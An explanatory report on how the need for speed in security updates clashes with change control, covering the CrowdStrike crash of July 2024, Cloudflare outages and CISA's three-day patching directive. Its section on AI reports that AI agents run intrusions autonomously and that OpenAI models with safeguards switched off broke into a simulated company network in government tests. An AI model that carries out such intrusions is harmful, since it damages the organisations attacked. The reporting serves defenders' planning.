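# Speed Pressure and Change Control in Automated Cyber Defence

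## What is change control, and why do security updates often bypass it?

Change control is the testing, review, staged release and recorded approval that a software change goes through before it reaches all live systems. Large software companies practise it because changes cause many of their incidents. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's workbook on running reliable services, releasing new programs or configuration triggers most of Google's incidents.

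Security software is a partial exception. Programs that block attacks automatically need new information about attacks many times a day, and their makers have often sent it by a fast path, a release route that skips some of the normal steps to deliver a change everywhere within seconds or minutes. This usually works, but a faulty update can take down the systems the tool is meant to protect. One from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, and faulty changes at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites around the world, made many of its customers' sites unreachable in 2019 and twice in 2025.

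### The path of an ordinary change

*Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes Cloudflare's normal release process. An engineer uploads altered code to a shared store, and a server builds it into a runnable program. Other engineers review the change. Once they approve it, the server builds the code again and runs the automated tests. If those pass, the system opens a change request, a ticket that records the change, which a manager or technical lead has to approve.

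The staged rollout begins only after this. Engineers release the change to a small group of machines, called a ring, and move on to larger rings if the earlier ones show no problems. In 2019, Cloudflare's first ring was a data centre nicknamed DOG, which served only the company's own employees. Next came PIG (for guinea pig), which handled a little traffic from non-paying customers, then three "canary" data centres with a mix of paying and non-paying customers, and then the rest of the world. A change took hours or days to go from DOG to global release.

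Code review catches problems an experienced reader can see in the code, such as a misunderstanding of the task or a construction engineers already know to be dangerous. Tests catch failures that somebody foresaw, and no suite covers everything. A unit test checks one function, an integration test checks that the parts work together, and a stress test checks behaviour under load. In 2019, Cloudflare's suite checked whether a filter blocked the right requests but not how much processor time it used, so a rule could pass even if it used up the whole processor.

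Running the change inside the company, which engineers call dogfooding, exposes faults that appear only in everyday use. At Microsoft, this ring includes hundreds of thousands of employees and millions of devices, according to *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint's Safe Deployment Practices* (Weber, 2024). Customers' systems still vary more than any company's own, so the canary ring is used to catch faults that depend on conditions the developers never reproduced.

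Monitoring makes a canary useful. Google gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests. If engineers send it 5% of the traffic, it causes 1% of all requests to fail (0.05 × 0.20). That is hard to spot on a graph of total errors, so engineers plot the canary's errors separately and compare them with those of the machines still on the old version, which makes the fault obvious. Software can then stop the rollout automatically if the two error rates differ too much. A canary that runs overnight can still miss a performance fault that appears only at busy hours, and one that lasts a few minutes may not receive enough varied traffic to be a meaningful test.

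Rollback returns machines to the version they ran before the change. It doesn't catch faults, but it reduces how long they cause damage. CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, recommends that companies write down the rollback steps in advance, check that the rollback worked and have an emergency stop that can halt a rollout midway. Automatic rollback works only if the machine is still running well enough to receive it.

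### What automated defensive tools are

An endpoint agent is security software on each computer that watches for attacks and blocks them. Examples include CrowdStrike's Falcon and Microsoft Defender for Endpoint. Watkiss's *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* describes how the agent made by Sophos works. One component intercepts an action, such as a program opening a file, and can delay it until another component returns a decision. The agent also looks for files being encrypted in bulk, a sign of ransomware, which is malicious software that locks data until the victim pays.

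A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests to a website and blocks those that match attack rules. Cloudflare's WAF had 3,868 rules in 2019. A bot filter estimates whether a person or a program sent each request. Cloudflare's bot filter uses a machine-learning model to score every request, and site owners choose which requests to block based on their scores.

Some systems go further and act on accounts and machines. Microsoft's *Automatic attack disruption* lists two such actions, neither of which needs prior human approval. "Device contain" cuts off communication with a suspicious computer, and "disable user" suspends a compromised account.

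### Code and content

All these tools receive both code releases, which change the program, and content updates, which deliver new detection rules or data without changing the program's code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), Graham-Cumming and Weber each describe both kinds of update. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers gave further figures at a hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing*, 2024).

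| Product and date | Code | Content |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike Falcon, before the July 2024 crash | Automated and manual tests, then the company's own machines, early adopters and all customers, who may stay one or two versions behind | 10 to 12 updates a day; an automatic validator checks each, then all customers get it in one session |
| Cloudflare, 2019 | Review, tests and a staged rollout over hours or days | 476 WAF rule changes in 60 days, about 8 a day; review and tests, then every machine within seconds |
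| Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, 2024 | Monthly; weeks of testing, then release by rings | Several updates a day; tests, then a gradual release that starts inside Microsoft |

The frequency of updates explains part of the difference. A process that takes days cannot handle eight or ten changes a day one after another. The rest comes from how engineers thought about content. CrowdStrike's design resembles a printed form. The form, a "Template Type", is code, and the company stress-tested it against any value that might appear in its fields. Each new detection rule, a "Template Instance", fills in the blanks. The company described the resulting file as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". On that view, a rule can only select among behaviours that engineers have already tested, so an automatic check of the filled-in form should be enough. Meyers told Congress that content had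 not gone through the process for code because it was "strictly configuration information", according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) adds that the company's checks had gone a decade without such an incident.

Cloudflare's fast path came partly from a feature customers liked. When a site owner changes a setting, a system called Quicksilver applies the change worldwide in seconds. Cloudflare's engineers also sent WAF rules through Quicksilver, which in 2019 typically reached every machine in under 2.3 seconds, so routine changes travelled as fast as urgent ones. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing further outages, acknowledges that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

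Rules can cause failures even though they are data, because a program has to act on them. The rule determines which piece of memory the program reads, which comparison it makes and how long it computes. A rule can refer to something that does not exist, which Meyers, quoted in Government Technology, compared to moving a chess piece to a place where the board has no square. A data file can also hold more entries than the program has reserved memory for, and the program will stop unless it has instructions for that case. Even a well-formed rule can need too much computation. Cloudflare's "simulate" mode measures what a new rule would block without blocking anything, but it runs the rule on live traffic, so the rule can still exhaust the processor.

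Cloudflare's *Code Orange* completion notice of May 2026 traced both of the company's 2025 outages to "code that assumed inputs would always be valid". Several vendors have narrowed the gap between how they release code and how they release other updates. CrowdStrike says it now treats content as code and releases it in rings. The CISA guide calls for "all code and configuration changes" to pass through defined phases, but lets companies choose a different pace for urgent security fixes.

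### Why faults in these tools do unusual damage

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, hardware and every running program. Windows runs ordinary applications outside the kernel, in user mode, where each has its own private memory, so a word processor can crash without affecting anything else. Code in kernel mode shares one memory space with the operating system, and according to Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode*, when a kernel driver (a component that runs there) crashes, the whole operating system crashes.

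Security companies accept that danger for several reasons, according to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024). A kernel driver can observe the entire system and load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. It is also harder for an attacker with administrator rights to switch off. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows architecture, told Channel Dive that a kernel driver can also stop a new process before it does anything, whereas user-mode software is notified only afterwards, which may be too late if the process runs briefly and does its harm at once.

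Not every part of a security product has to run in the kernel. Microsoft recommends using a small kernel sensor to collect data and enforce decisions, and reading content in user mode, where a failed process can restart. Defender follows this pattern. Weber writes that its frequent detection updates cannot go through the monthly process, so Microsoft sends them only to user-mode components. Other vendors disagree about how far this approach can go, and Meyers told Congress that the kernel was the most effective place for security software under the current Windows design. In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a platform for running security products outside the kernel, but Channel Dive reports that customers may wait years for results.

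Early loading makes a crash harder to undo. Windows requires each antivirus vendor to supply a driver that starts near the beginning of the boot sequence, and Sophos has four other kernel drivers. If a component that loads during startup crashes, restarting the computer may only repeat the crash, perhaps before the machine can download a fix.

A WAF or bot filter causes damage differently, because every request to the website passes through it. Cloudflare (2025) explains in its account of that November's outage that its central proxy, the software that relays requests between visitors and sites, applies WAF rules and bot scores to each request. When a module inside the proxy fails and the proxy has no safe way to carry on, visitors see an error page even though the website's own servers are working.

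A bad update can also reach many machines at once. CrowdStrike counted 298 of the Fortune 500 companies and 43 of the 50 US states among its customers in April 2024. An organisation that installs an agent usually wants it on every computer, including the backups. If all of them receive the same bad update within a few minutes, the backups fail along with the machines they were meant to replace.

### Failing open, closed or stale

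Designers can decide in advance what a tool does when it meets an error. A tool that fails open lets traffic through unchecked, one that fails closed blocks it, and one that fails stale keeps using the last good version of its rules or data. Failing open keeps a website running but undefended, and an attacker who learns how to trigger the error can use it to get in. Failing closed means that a fault in the tool causes an outage. Failing stale often does the least harm, since the old rules still stop older attacks, but it requires a good copy to fall back on.

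Cloudflare now prefers to keep using old data where it can. If its bot filter receives a data file it cannot read, it should keep the old file, or let the traffic through if there is no old file. For each other product, Cloudflare's engineers have chosen whether to fail open or closed by asking whether reduced service is better than none. An endpoint agent in the kernel has less room for such choices. It has to catch an error before the error crashes Windows, because after a crash none of its code is running.

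### Three things that have to be fast

People who say cyber defence must be fast may mean any of three activities, and the case for skipping a check is different for each.

When a vendor's researchers see a new attack technique, they write a detection rule that recognises it and send the rule to customers as a content update. The delay that matters is the time from the technique's discovery until customers' machines can recognise it. A bad rule can reach every customer at once.

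Fixing a flaw means replacing the defective code, usually with a patch from the software's maker. The customer often has to test the patch and may have to restart machines. Defenders try to finish within the time to exploit, the interval between a flaw becoming public and its first use in an attack. The CISA guide warns that releasing a patch can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Detection rules are faster to deploy and can give defenders more time to patch. In May 2019 Cloudflare sent out a WAF rule against a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, and it saw a surge of attempts to exploit the flaw soon after the announcement. The rule protected sites whose owners had not yet installed the patch, but the flaw stayed on their servers until they did.

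When an attacker is already inside an organisation's network, responding requires no new software, only a decision to cut off a machine or suspend an account. In one case Microsoft describes, attackers tried to encrypt computers across a network about half an hour after their activity began. Defender had already flagged and contained the account they were using, and the computers running Defender were not encrypted. A staged rollout is little help here because the decision concerns one account at one moment. The effects of a mistake are also more local than those of a bad rule, though suspending the wrong administrator or isolating a central server can still halt an organisation's work.

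## How fast does defence have to be?

Defenders have to write detection rules and fix flaws within the time to exploit, because a rule or a patch prevents an attack only if it is in place before the attacker arrives. The time they have to cut off an intruder who controls one machine depends on how quickly that intruder can reach others. Many of the published figures come from companies that sell security products and have a reason to publish alarming ones, so it matters how they counted.

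### How soon attackers use a new flaw

Checkmarx, a company that sells tools for finding software flaws, has measured the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack. By its count, the median was 840 days in 2018 and is now under two days, according to Heaton's *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (2026). Checkmarx's researchers expect it to fall to one minute by 2028.

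That median covers only the flaws that attackers exploited. Researchers counted 3,769 confirmed exploited flaws among 253,912 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, or about 1.5%. The other 98.5% have no known attack yet from which to calculate a deadline for fixing them. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), highlighted the research in his weekly newsletter in September (Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*).

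The size of the fall also depends on how the flaws are grouped. A flaw disclosed in 2018 has had eight years to be exploited for the first time, while one disclosed this spring has had a few months. If Checkmarx grouped flaws by year of disclosure, the recent median would be short partly because the flaws that take longer to exploit have not been exploited yet. The interval has probably shrunk a great deal, but a straight line from 840 days to one minute is a weak basis for planning.

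The time to exploit can also be negative, when attackers use a flaw before the software's maker or the public knows about it. Faster patching doesn't help then, because there is no patch. Defenders have to rely on a detection rule, if somebody can write one, or take the system off the internet.

### How long organisations take to patch

Verizon, which sells network and security services, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches, according to Paubox's *Federal agencies now have 72 hours to fix dangerous vulnerabilities*. Heaton reports that about 31% of them began with an attacker exploiting a flaw, making this a more common starting point than stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years.

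CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

"Fully" is a strict standard that an organisation may miss because of a few forgotten machines. But if the 43 days cover only completed fixes, the figure leaves out the worst cases. Either way, the delay is about twenty times Checkmarx's two days.

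Most of that delay occurs on the customer's side, after the patch exists. *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) attributes it to the number of updates. Researchers keep finding more flaws, each flaw requires another update, and an organisation can apply only so many. Carpenter works for Minimus, which sells software images with fewer known flaws, so the argument serves his employer's interests, but it is consistent with the Verizon figures. Delivering a patch an hour sooner does little for a customer who will install it six weeks later.

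### How fast an intruder moves

An intruder who breaks into one computer usually needs to reach others, because the first rarely holds the data or administrator rights the intruder wants. CrowdStrike calls the time before the intruder moves to another machine "breakout time". Its 2025 Global Threat Report put the average at 48 minutes for the criminal intrusions it tracked in 2024, and the fastest at 51 seconds. CrowdStrike sells both the agent that detects such intrusions and a service that responds to them. The average excludes intruders who never got past the first machine.

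Even with those reservations, the timescale is quite different from that of patching. A security team that takes an hour to open an alert will typically be too late, and nobody can read an alert, judge it and act on it in 51 seconds. The timescale was similar in the Microsoft case, in which attackers tried to encrypt a network about half an hour after their activity began.

Patching speed does not matter in many of these cases. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password does not need an unpatched flaw, and afterwards can often use the administration tools already on the machine.

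### What AI has changed

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC warned about attackers who use AI agents (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The agency had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers use what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets an AI model run an attack largely by itself. Developers originally built these for red teaming, in which an organisation hires people to attack it and report what they find. The most prominent is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

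The NCSC found that these tools exploit familiar kinds of weakness and can do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't do before. But they make attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. The agents search exhaustively, learn immediately from each failure and cost little to run at scale, partly because cheap open models are now good enough. Many organisations had unintentionally relied on nobody looking for their weaknesses, but a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that "might once have gone unnoticed for years can be found in minutes".

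The tools are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now, but the NCSC does not expect that to last if developers start to build for stealth. David Chismon, who co-wrote the warning, has separately said that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

A week later the NCSC published a second post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), prompted by a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the details. AISI builds simulated company networks, called ranges, and has AI models attack them from start to finish. Its newest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a firm that produces sensitive research. The range follows many recommended defensive practices, and AISI did not plant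 any flaws for the models to find.

AISI ran three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, on a cyber range it had spent five months building. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, at a median estimated cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, at a median of $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. No publicly released model had completed AISI's earlier range before April 2026.

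The range had no security team, cloud systems or real users, and it was smaller than most company networks. A configuration mistake also let the models reach more of the internal network at the start than AISI planned, though they began without any usernames or passwords. AISI therefore draws no conclusion about whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. The NCSC still thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. AISI estimates that open models trail the leading ones by four to six months, so the NCSC expects similar ability to be freely available during 2027.

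These results bear only indirectly on the time to exploit. AISI timed a whole intrusion, whereas the time from patch to exploit depends on a narrower task, working out from a published fix how to attack machines that lack it. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) says that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and its exploitation. A model that can find its own way through a network with no planted flaw, for less than the price of a day of a consultant's time, can probably do the narrower task too. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use, now tells providers to assume that attackers can automate the exploitation of any flaw unless there is evidence that they can't.

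### CISA's three-day deadline

The best example of a government turning these pressures into deadlines is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued on 10 June 2026. It binds US federal civilian agencies, apart from national security systems, and CISA encourages everybody else to follow it. The old directive gave agencies 14 days for most flaws in the exploited-flaws catalogue, whatever the circumstances. The new one has agencies answer four questions about each flaw on each machine:

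- Is the machine exposed, meaning that somebody outside the agency's network can reach it?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of known exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploitation?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions, and each agency has to work out the first for itself. The sixteen possible combinations of answers lead to five outcomes. The table follows Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) and The HIPAA Journal's *CISA Instructs Federal Agencies to Adopt Risk-Based Approach for Vulnerability Remediation*. Tenable, which sells software for tracking flaws, welcomed the directive as a vindication of its own approach.

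| Deadline | Flaws it applies to |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | Known exploited flaws that give total control |
| 3 days | On exposed machines where the attack can be automated: known exploited flaws that give partial control, and flaws that give total control even if nobody is known to have exploited them |
| 14 days | Most other known exploited flaws, and several high-risk combinations without known exploitation |
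| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an automatable flaw that gives partial control of an internal machine |
| Next scheduled upgrade | Flaws that meet none of the four criteria |

Carpenter points out that the deadlines are counted in calendar days, so the fix for a flaw announced on a Friday may be due on Monday. Agencies have to start meeting the deadlines on 7 December 2026.

CISA tried the scheme on the flaws at one large agency. About 1% fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that he expected the deferrals to free up time for the urgent patches. But one agency is weak evidence for a government-wide forecast, and 1% can still be a lot of work. At that rate, an agency with 200,000 instances of unpatched flaws would have 2,000 to fix in three days. CyberScoop reports that Tod Beardsley, who used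 to run CISA's exploited-flaws catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Lawyers at Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The patching company Action1, by contrast, argues in *CISA BOD 26-04* that 72 hours may be too long.

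For change control, the most important question is whether three days leaves room to test a patch before installing it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out, hour by hour, the sequence CISA recommends for the most serious cases. The clock starts when CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue. The agency works out within two hours whether the flaw calls for the emergency procedure. Between hours 2 and 24, staff save evidence that would be lost when a machine powers down, then apply the patch. They spend the remaining two days looking for signs of a break-in and writing a report.

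That sequence has no separate testing step. An agency that wants to try the patch on a few machines first has to fit the trial into the same 24 hours or use some of the time left before the three-day limit. Carpenter expects the greatest difficulty at large organisations with a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes before they go live. A board that meets once a week could first see the request after the deadline has passed.

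Mitigation, which means making a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, is the main source of relief from patching deadlines. The Wiley Rein lawyers read CISA's guidance as treating the patch as the default fix, with agencies told to contact CISA if a patch would cause "severe difficulty". But an agency that takes a machine off the internet usually gets longer to patch it. FedRAMP goes further for cloud providers, who no longer need a full fix under the directive once they have mitigated a flaw so that attackers can't automate its exploitation or can't reach it from the internet. That seems to leave room for a WAF rule that reliably blocks the attack. If so, a rule that takes an hour to write could give defenders days to test a patch properly.

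The NCSC advises faster patching than CISA does. In its December post, it asked organisations to patch their internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", but it gave higher priority to taking systems off the internet than to patching them faster.

### The case that seconds rarely matter

Some practitioners think the focus on speed overlooks how most intrusions happen. Whitehouse, writing in *CTO at NCSC Summary* in November, acknowledged that the AI-run attacks were fast and large-scale but described the flaws they find as "low sophistication and well understood". He recommended that organisations know what they expose to attackers and expose less of it. In its own warning, the NCSC similarly concluded that good basic practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

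According to The HIPAA Journal, CISA generally does not see attackers take over core networks through product flaws. Attackers instead use legitimate tools already on the network, a practice known as living off the land. Better defences include dividing the network into separate zones and requiring logins that a fake website cannot capture, and neither depends on releasing anything quickly.

The Verizon figures support both sides. The sceptics can point out that roughly 69% of breaches began with something other than an exploited flaw. An organisation that leaves three quarters of the known exploited flaws unfixed also has delays measured in weeks, so delivering updates seconds faster would not have saved it. But exploitation is now the most common way in, and AI agents that search continuously make old flaws more dangerous than they were when people had to find them.

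The sceptics' argument is much stronger for patches and rules than for response. Patches cannot stop stolen passwords or living off the land, so defence against these methods depends more on someone noticing the intruder. If the intruder may reach a second machine within the hour, noticing the next morning is too late. Whitehouse also warned that organisations without strong operational discipline risk being overwhelmed by the volume of AI-run attacks, and a team with too many alerts responds more slowly. Rapid response is the job for which automation has the clearest case, but Chismon doubts that the more autonomous kind is ready.

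### Which jobs need seconds, hours or days

A security tool can block an attack in a fraction of a second, as when an endpoint agent stops a program from encrypting files or a WAF rejects a request, because it already has the rule and nobody has to release anything at that moment. The next step is cutting off a machine or an account. Based on CrowdStrike's figures, this should happen within minutes of a reliable alert, and within a minute in the fastest cases.

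Most new detection rules need to go out within hours. If the median time for attackers to start using a new flaw is two days, a vendor that delivers a rule in an hour instead of a few seconds uses about 2% of that time. But half of exploited flaws are attacked sooner than the median, and once a mass attack has begun, every hour means more victims, so the most urgent rules may need to go out in minutes. Those are a small part of the eight to twelve content updates a day that vendors were sending, and the routine ones can wait.

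An exposed machine with a flaw that attackers are using also needs patching within hours, or at most within the three days that CISA allows. For most other flaws, two weeks or two months is defensible. At the agency that CISA examined, most could wait for the next upgrade. Organisations that take 43 days to patch urgent flaws would gain far more from deciding sooner and testing in parallel than from faster vendor releases.

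A vendor also has to respond within seconds or minutes when it sends out a faulty rule, even if no attack is under way. The damage grows with every machine that receives the rule, so the vendor has to be able to stop the release and withdraw the rule at least as fast as it can send one.

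## How did one CrowdStrike update crash millions of computers?

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update of 19 July 2024 after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), and many could not start properly until someone repaired them by hand. The fault was a mismatch between two parts of CrowdStrike's software. One part listed 21 pieces of information for a certain kind of detection rule, but the other supplied only 20. For almost five months, until this update, no rule used the 21st.

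Nearly all the public evidence about the cause comes from CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published on 6 August. CrowdStrike has reasons to describe its own mistake kindly, but the analysis includes part of a crash dump, a record of the computer's memory at the moment of the crash, which lets outside engineers check the technical explanation. Microsoft had also already published its own analysis of the crashes. No similar evidence supports CrowdStrike's description of its internal tests.

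### How a detection rule reaches a computer

CrowdStrike calls its endpoint agent a sensor, and the content updates it sends to the agent Rapid Response Content.

Each rule is based on a Template Type, a blank form that is part of the agent's code, so customers receive a new Template Type only with a new version of the agent. A separate Template Type Definitions file records how many fields each form has and what data belongs in them. A detection engineer creates a rule, called a Template Instance, by filling in the form on a screen whose layout comes from that file.

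Each field of a rule holds a pattern to compare with something happening on the computer. Engineers write the patterns as regular expressions, a notation for describing text. A wildcard is a pattern that matches anything, so a rule that checks only one fact can have a specific pattern in one field and wildcards in the others.

The Content Validator, a program in CrowdStrike's cloud, checks the rule against the definitions file. CrowdStrike then packs the rule into a channel file and sends it to customers' computers, where the agent saves it to disk. The Content Interpreter, a part of the agent that runs in the Windows kernel, reads the file. When a relevant event occurs, other code in the agent gives the interpreter a list of facts about the event, called inputs. The interpreter compares each input with the pattern in the rule's corresponding field.

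The 19 July rules concerned named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) says the update targeted malicious pipes that the company had recently seen in command-and-control frameworks, the software attackers use to direct computers they have broken into. The company's preliminary review described the purpose more loosely, as gathering data on possible new attack techniques. Both accounts present the update as a routine release.

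### Twenty-one fields and twenty inputs

CrowdStrike introduced the Template Type for named pipes in version 7.11 of the agent, which became generally available on 28 February 2024. The definitions file gave this Template Type 21 fields, but the agent's code supplied the interpreter with 20 inputs.

The mismatch did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard. A wildcard accepts any value, so the interpreter did not need to look the value up. Every rule that CrowdStrike released for this Template Type before July had a wildcard in that field.

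On 19 July the company released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. To apply it, the interpreter had to fetch the 21st input. The inputs were stored as a list of eight-byte addresses, each pointing to where one input's details began in memory. The list held only 20 addresses, but the interpreter did not check its length, so it read whichever eight bytes came next, an error called an out-of-bounds read.

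The addresses in the published crash dump show that the record describing the first input began immediately after the list, so those bytes were the start of that record. The interpreter used them as an address. The code checked that the address was not zero, which would have meant a missing input. Because it was not zero, the interpreter tried to read from that address, where there was no valid memory.

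Because the interpreter runs in the kernel, the error crashed Windows itself and produced a blue screen. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from bad content, but according to the Windows error report in the crash dump, a program's ordinary error handling cannot catch this type of fault.

Computers crashed the next time Windows notified the agent of activity on a pipe or similar channel. Ordinary programs use these channels constantly, so few computers can have run for long after loading the file. Attackers could not have used the flaw to take over a machine, according to CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer. The interpreter read from the wrong place in memory but never wrote to it.

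### Why the existing checks missed the fault

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told a congressional hearing in September 2024 that staff had followed the company's process and that the process was at fault (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). Several checks should have caught the mistake before it reached customers, and each missed it for a specific reason.

- **Development tests.** CrowdStrike tested the new Template Type by hand and with 12 automated test cases, which ran on every version of Windows that the agent supports. The tests confirmed that data flowed through correctly and produced the right alerts. Staff chose the contents of the test rules by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field of every one.
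- **Release tests for the agent.** Version 7.11 went through CrowdStrike's own staged rollout and Microsoft's certification programme for drivers. The certification tests use the newest channel files available at the time, so they could not include a rule that CrowdStrike wrote in July.
- **The stress test.** On 5 March, CrowdStrike ran a test rule on a variety of operating systems and workloads to measure its effect on performance and the number of detections. The rule was built to match any possible value in each field. That made it a demanding test of speed, but it never required the interpreter to look up the 21st input.
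- **The Content Validator.** It compared each rule with the definitions file, which gave 21 fields, and the July rule had 21. The validator was checking one CrowdStrike file against another. Neither one recorded how many inputs the code on customers' computers supplied.
- **Earlier releases.** CrowdStrike released the first rule of this type on 5 March and three more between 8 and 24 April. All four worked, and all four had a wildcard in the last field.

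CrowdStrike said it released the July rules because of the stress test, its trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases. The stress test and the four earlier releases had all exercised the same 20 inputs, so each new success added very little evidence. A thirteenth automated test case filled in the same way would not have helped, but one with a specific pattern in the last field would have crashed a test machine before the February release.

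### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC on a Friday and replaced it with a corrected version at 05:27. The update crashed Windows computers that were running version 7.11 or later of CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor and downloaded the file between those times. Mac and Linux computers do not use this file, and computers that came online after 05:27 received the corrected version.

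The release came just after midnight in New York and early in the afternoon in Sydney. American office laptops that were switched off for the night were safe, but servers that ran around the clock were likely to receive the file. The timing probably made the damage worse in the United States, because organisations tend to depend most on the machines they never switch off. Microsoft estimated that the update hit less than 1% of all Windows computers, and attributed the wide disruption to the number of CrowdStrike customers that run critical services.

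Hospitals postponed procedures, airlines grounded flights and some emergency call centres stopped working. The chairman of the House subcommittee listed US Customs and Border Protection, the Social Security Administration and CISA among the federal agencies affected.

### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the computers

The agent had saved the bad file on each computer's disk, so a crashed computer read it again on restarting, and the next notification crashed Windows again. The computer could avoid another crash only by downloading the corrected file first. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart on a wired network, because a cable connects to the internet considerably faster than Wi-Fi, making the download more likely to finish before the next crash.

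If that failed, somebody had to remove the file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave the steps: start the computer in Safe Mode or the Windows recovery environment, open CrowdStrike's folder, delete the file whose name begins with C-00000291, and restart normally. This took only a few minutes per machine, but an organisation with thousands of crashed machines had to repeat it on each one.

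Disk encryption added another step for the many organisations that protect their computers with BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, because a technician may need a recovery key to open an encrypted disk from outside the normal startup. CrowdStrike published guides to finding those keys in half a dozen common management systems. Administrators of virtual servers in a cloud provider's data centre had no physical keyboard to use for the repair. They could disconnect the server's virtual disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file and reconnect the disk to the original server, or they could restore a copy saved before 04:09.

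At the hearing, Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi said that in rural areas it could have taken days to get the right technician to a site. Meyers said he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer.

Better tools followed over the next few days. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft released a USB recovery tool on Saturday 20 July. On Monday, CrowdStrike (2024) published instructions for making two startup disks. One deleted the bad file with little human involvement, after asking for the BitLocker key where necessary, and the other started the computer in Safe Mode so that a technician could delete the file. Both still needed a person at the machine. On 23 July CrowdStrike added the file to its cloud list of harmful files, which could stop the repeated crashes without a visit if a computer's network connection was good enough. Customers on its US government systems had to request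 this. Meyers told Congress that the number of computers coming back rose sharply once automated recovery began.

CrowdStrike tracked the recovery by comparing the number of Windows agents online with the number before the update. More than 97% were online by the evening of 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining gap was within the usual weekly variation. But the comparison includes computers that never crashed, so it overstates how quickly the crashed ones were repaired. If half of the computers had crashed, for instance, 97% online would mean that about 6% of the crashed ones were still down after five days.

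Criminals exploited the confusion. CrowdStrike published its first warning about them at 20:30 UTC on 19 July, about 16 hours after the update's release. Over the following week it described a fake recovery manual and a fake Falcon update, both of which installed data-stealing software.

### What it cost

The best-known estimate of the losses comes from the insurance company Parametrix. It calculated that the outage affected a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and cost them $5.4 billion, or about $43 million per affected company. The estimate leaves out smaller businesses, public bodies and every organisation outside the United States, so the worldwide total must be higher, though nobody has a reliable figure.

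Airlines suffered especially badly. A VentureBeat article a year later put the number of cancelled flights worldwide at 5,078. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at more than $500 million, according to Fortune (2024), but it was seeking damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft at the time, which gave it a reason to estimate high. If this estimate and the one for the Fortune 500's total losses are both right, Delta bore almost a tenth of that total.

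### Six missing checks and their fixes

The August analysis lists six findings. Each amounts to a check that was missing or inadequate, and CrowdStrike gave a fix for each.

| Missing check | What it would have caught | Fix and date |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the number of fields in the definitions file with the number of inputs in the code whenever CrowdStrike builds the agent | The mismatch, before the February release | Written on 19 July and in use from 27 July |
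| Make the interpreter check the length of the list before reading from it | The out-of-bounds read, so that Windows would have kept running | Added on 25 July; due to reach customers with version 7.11 or later by 9 August |
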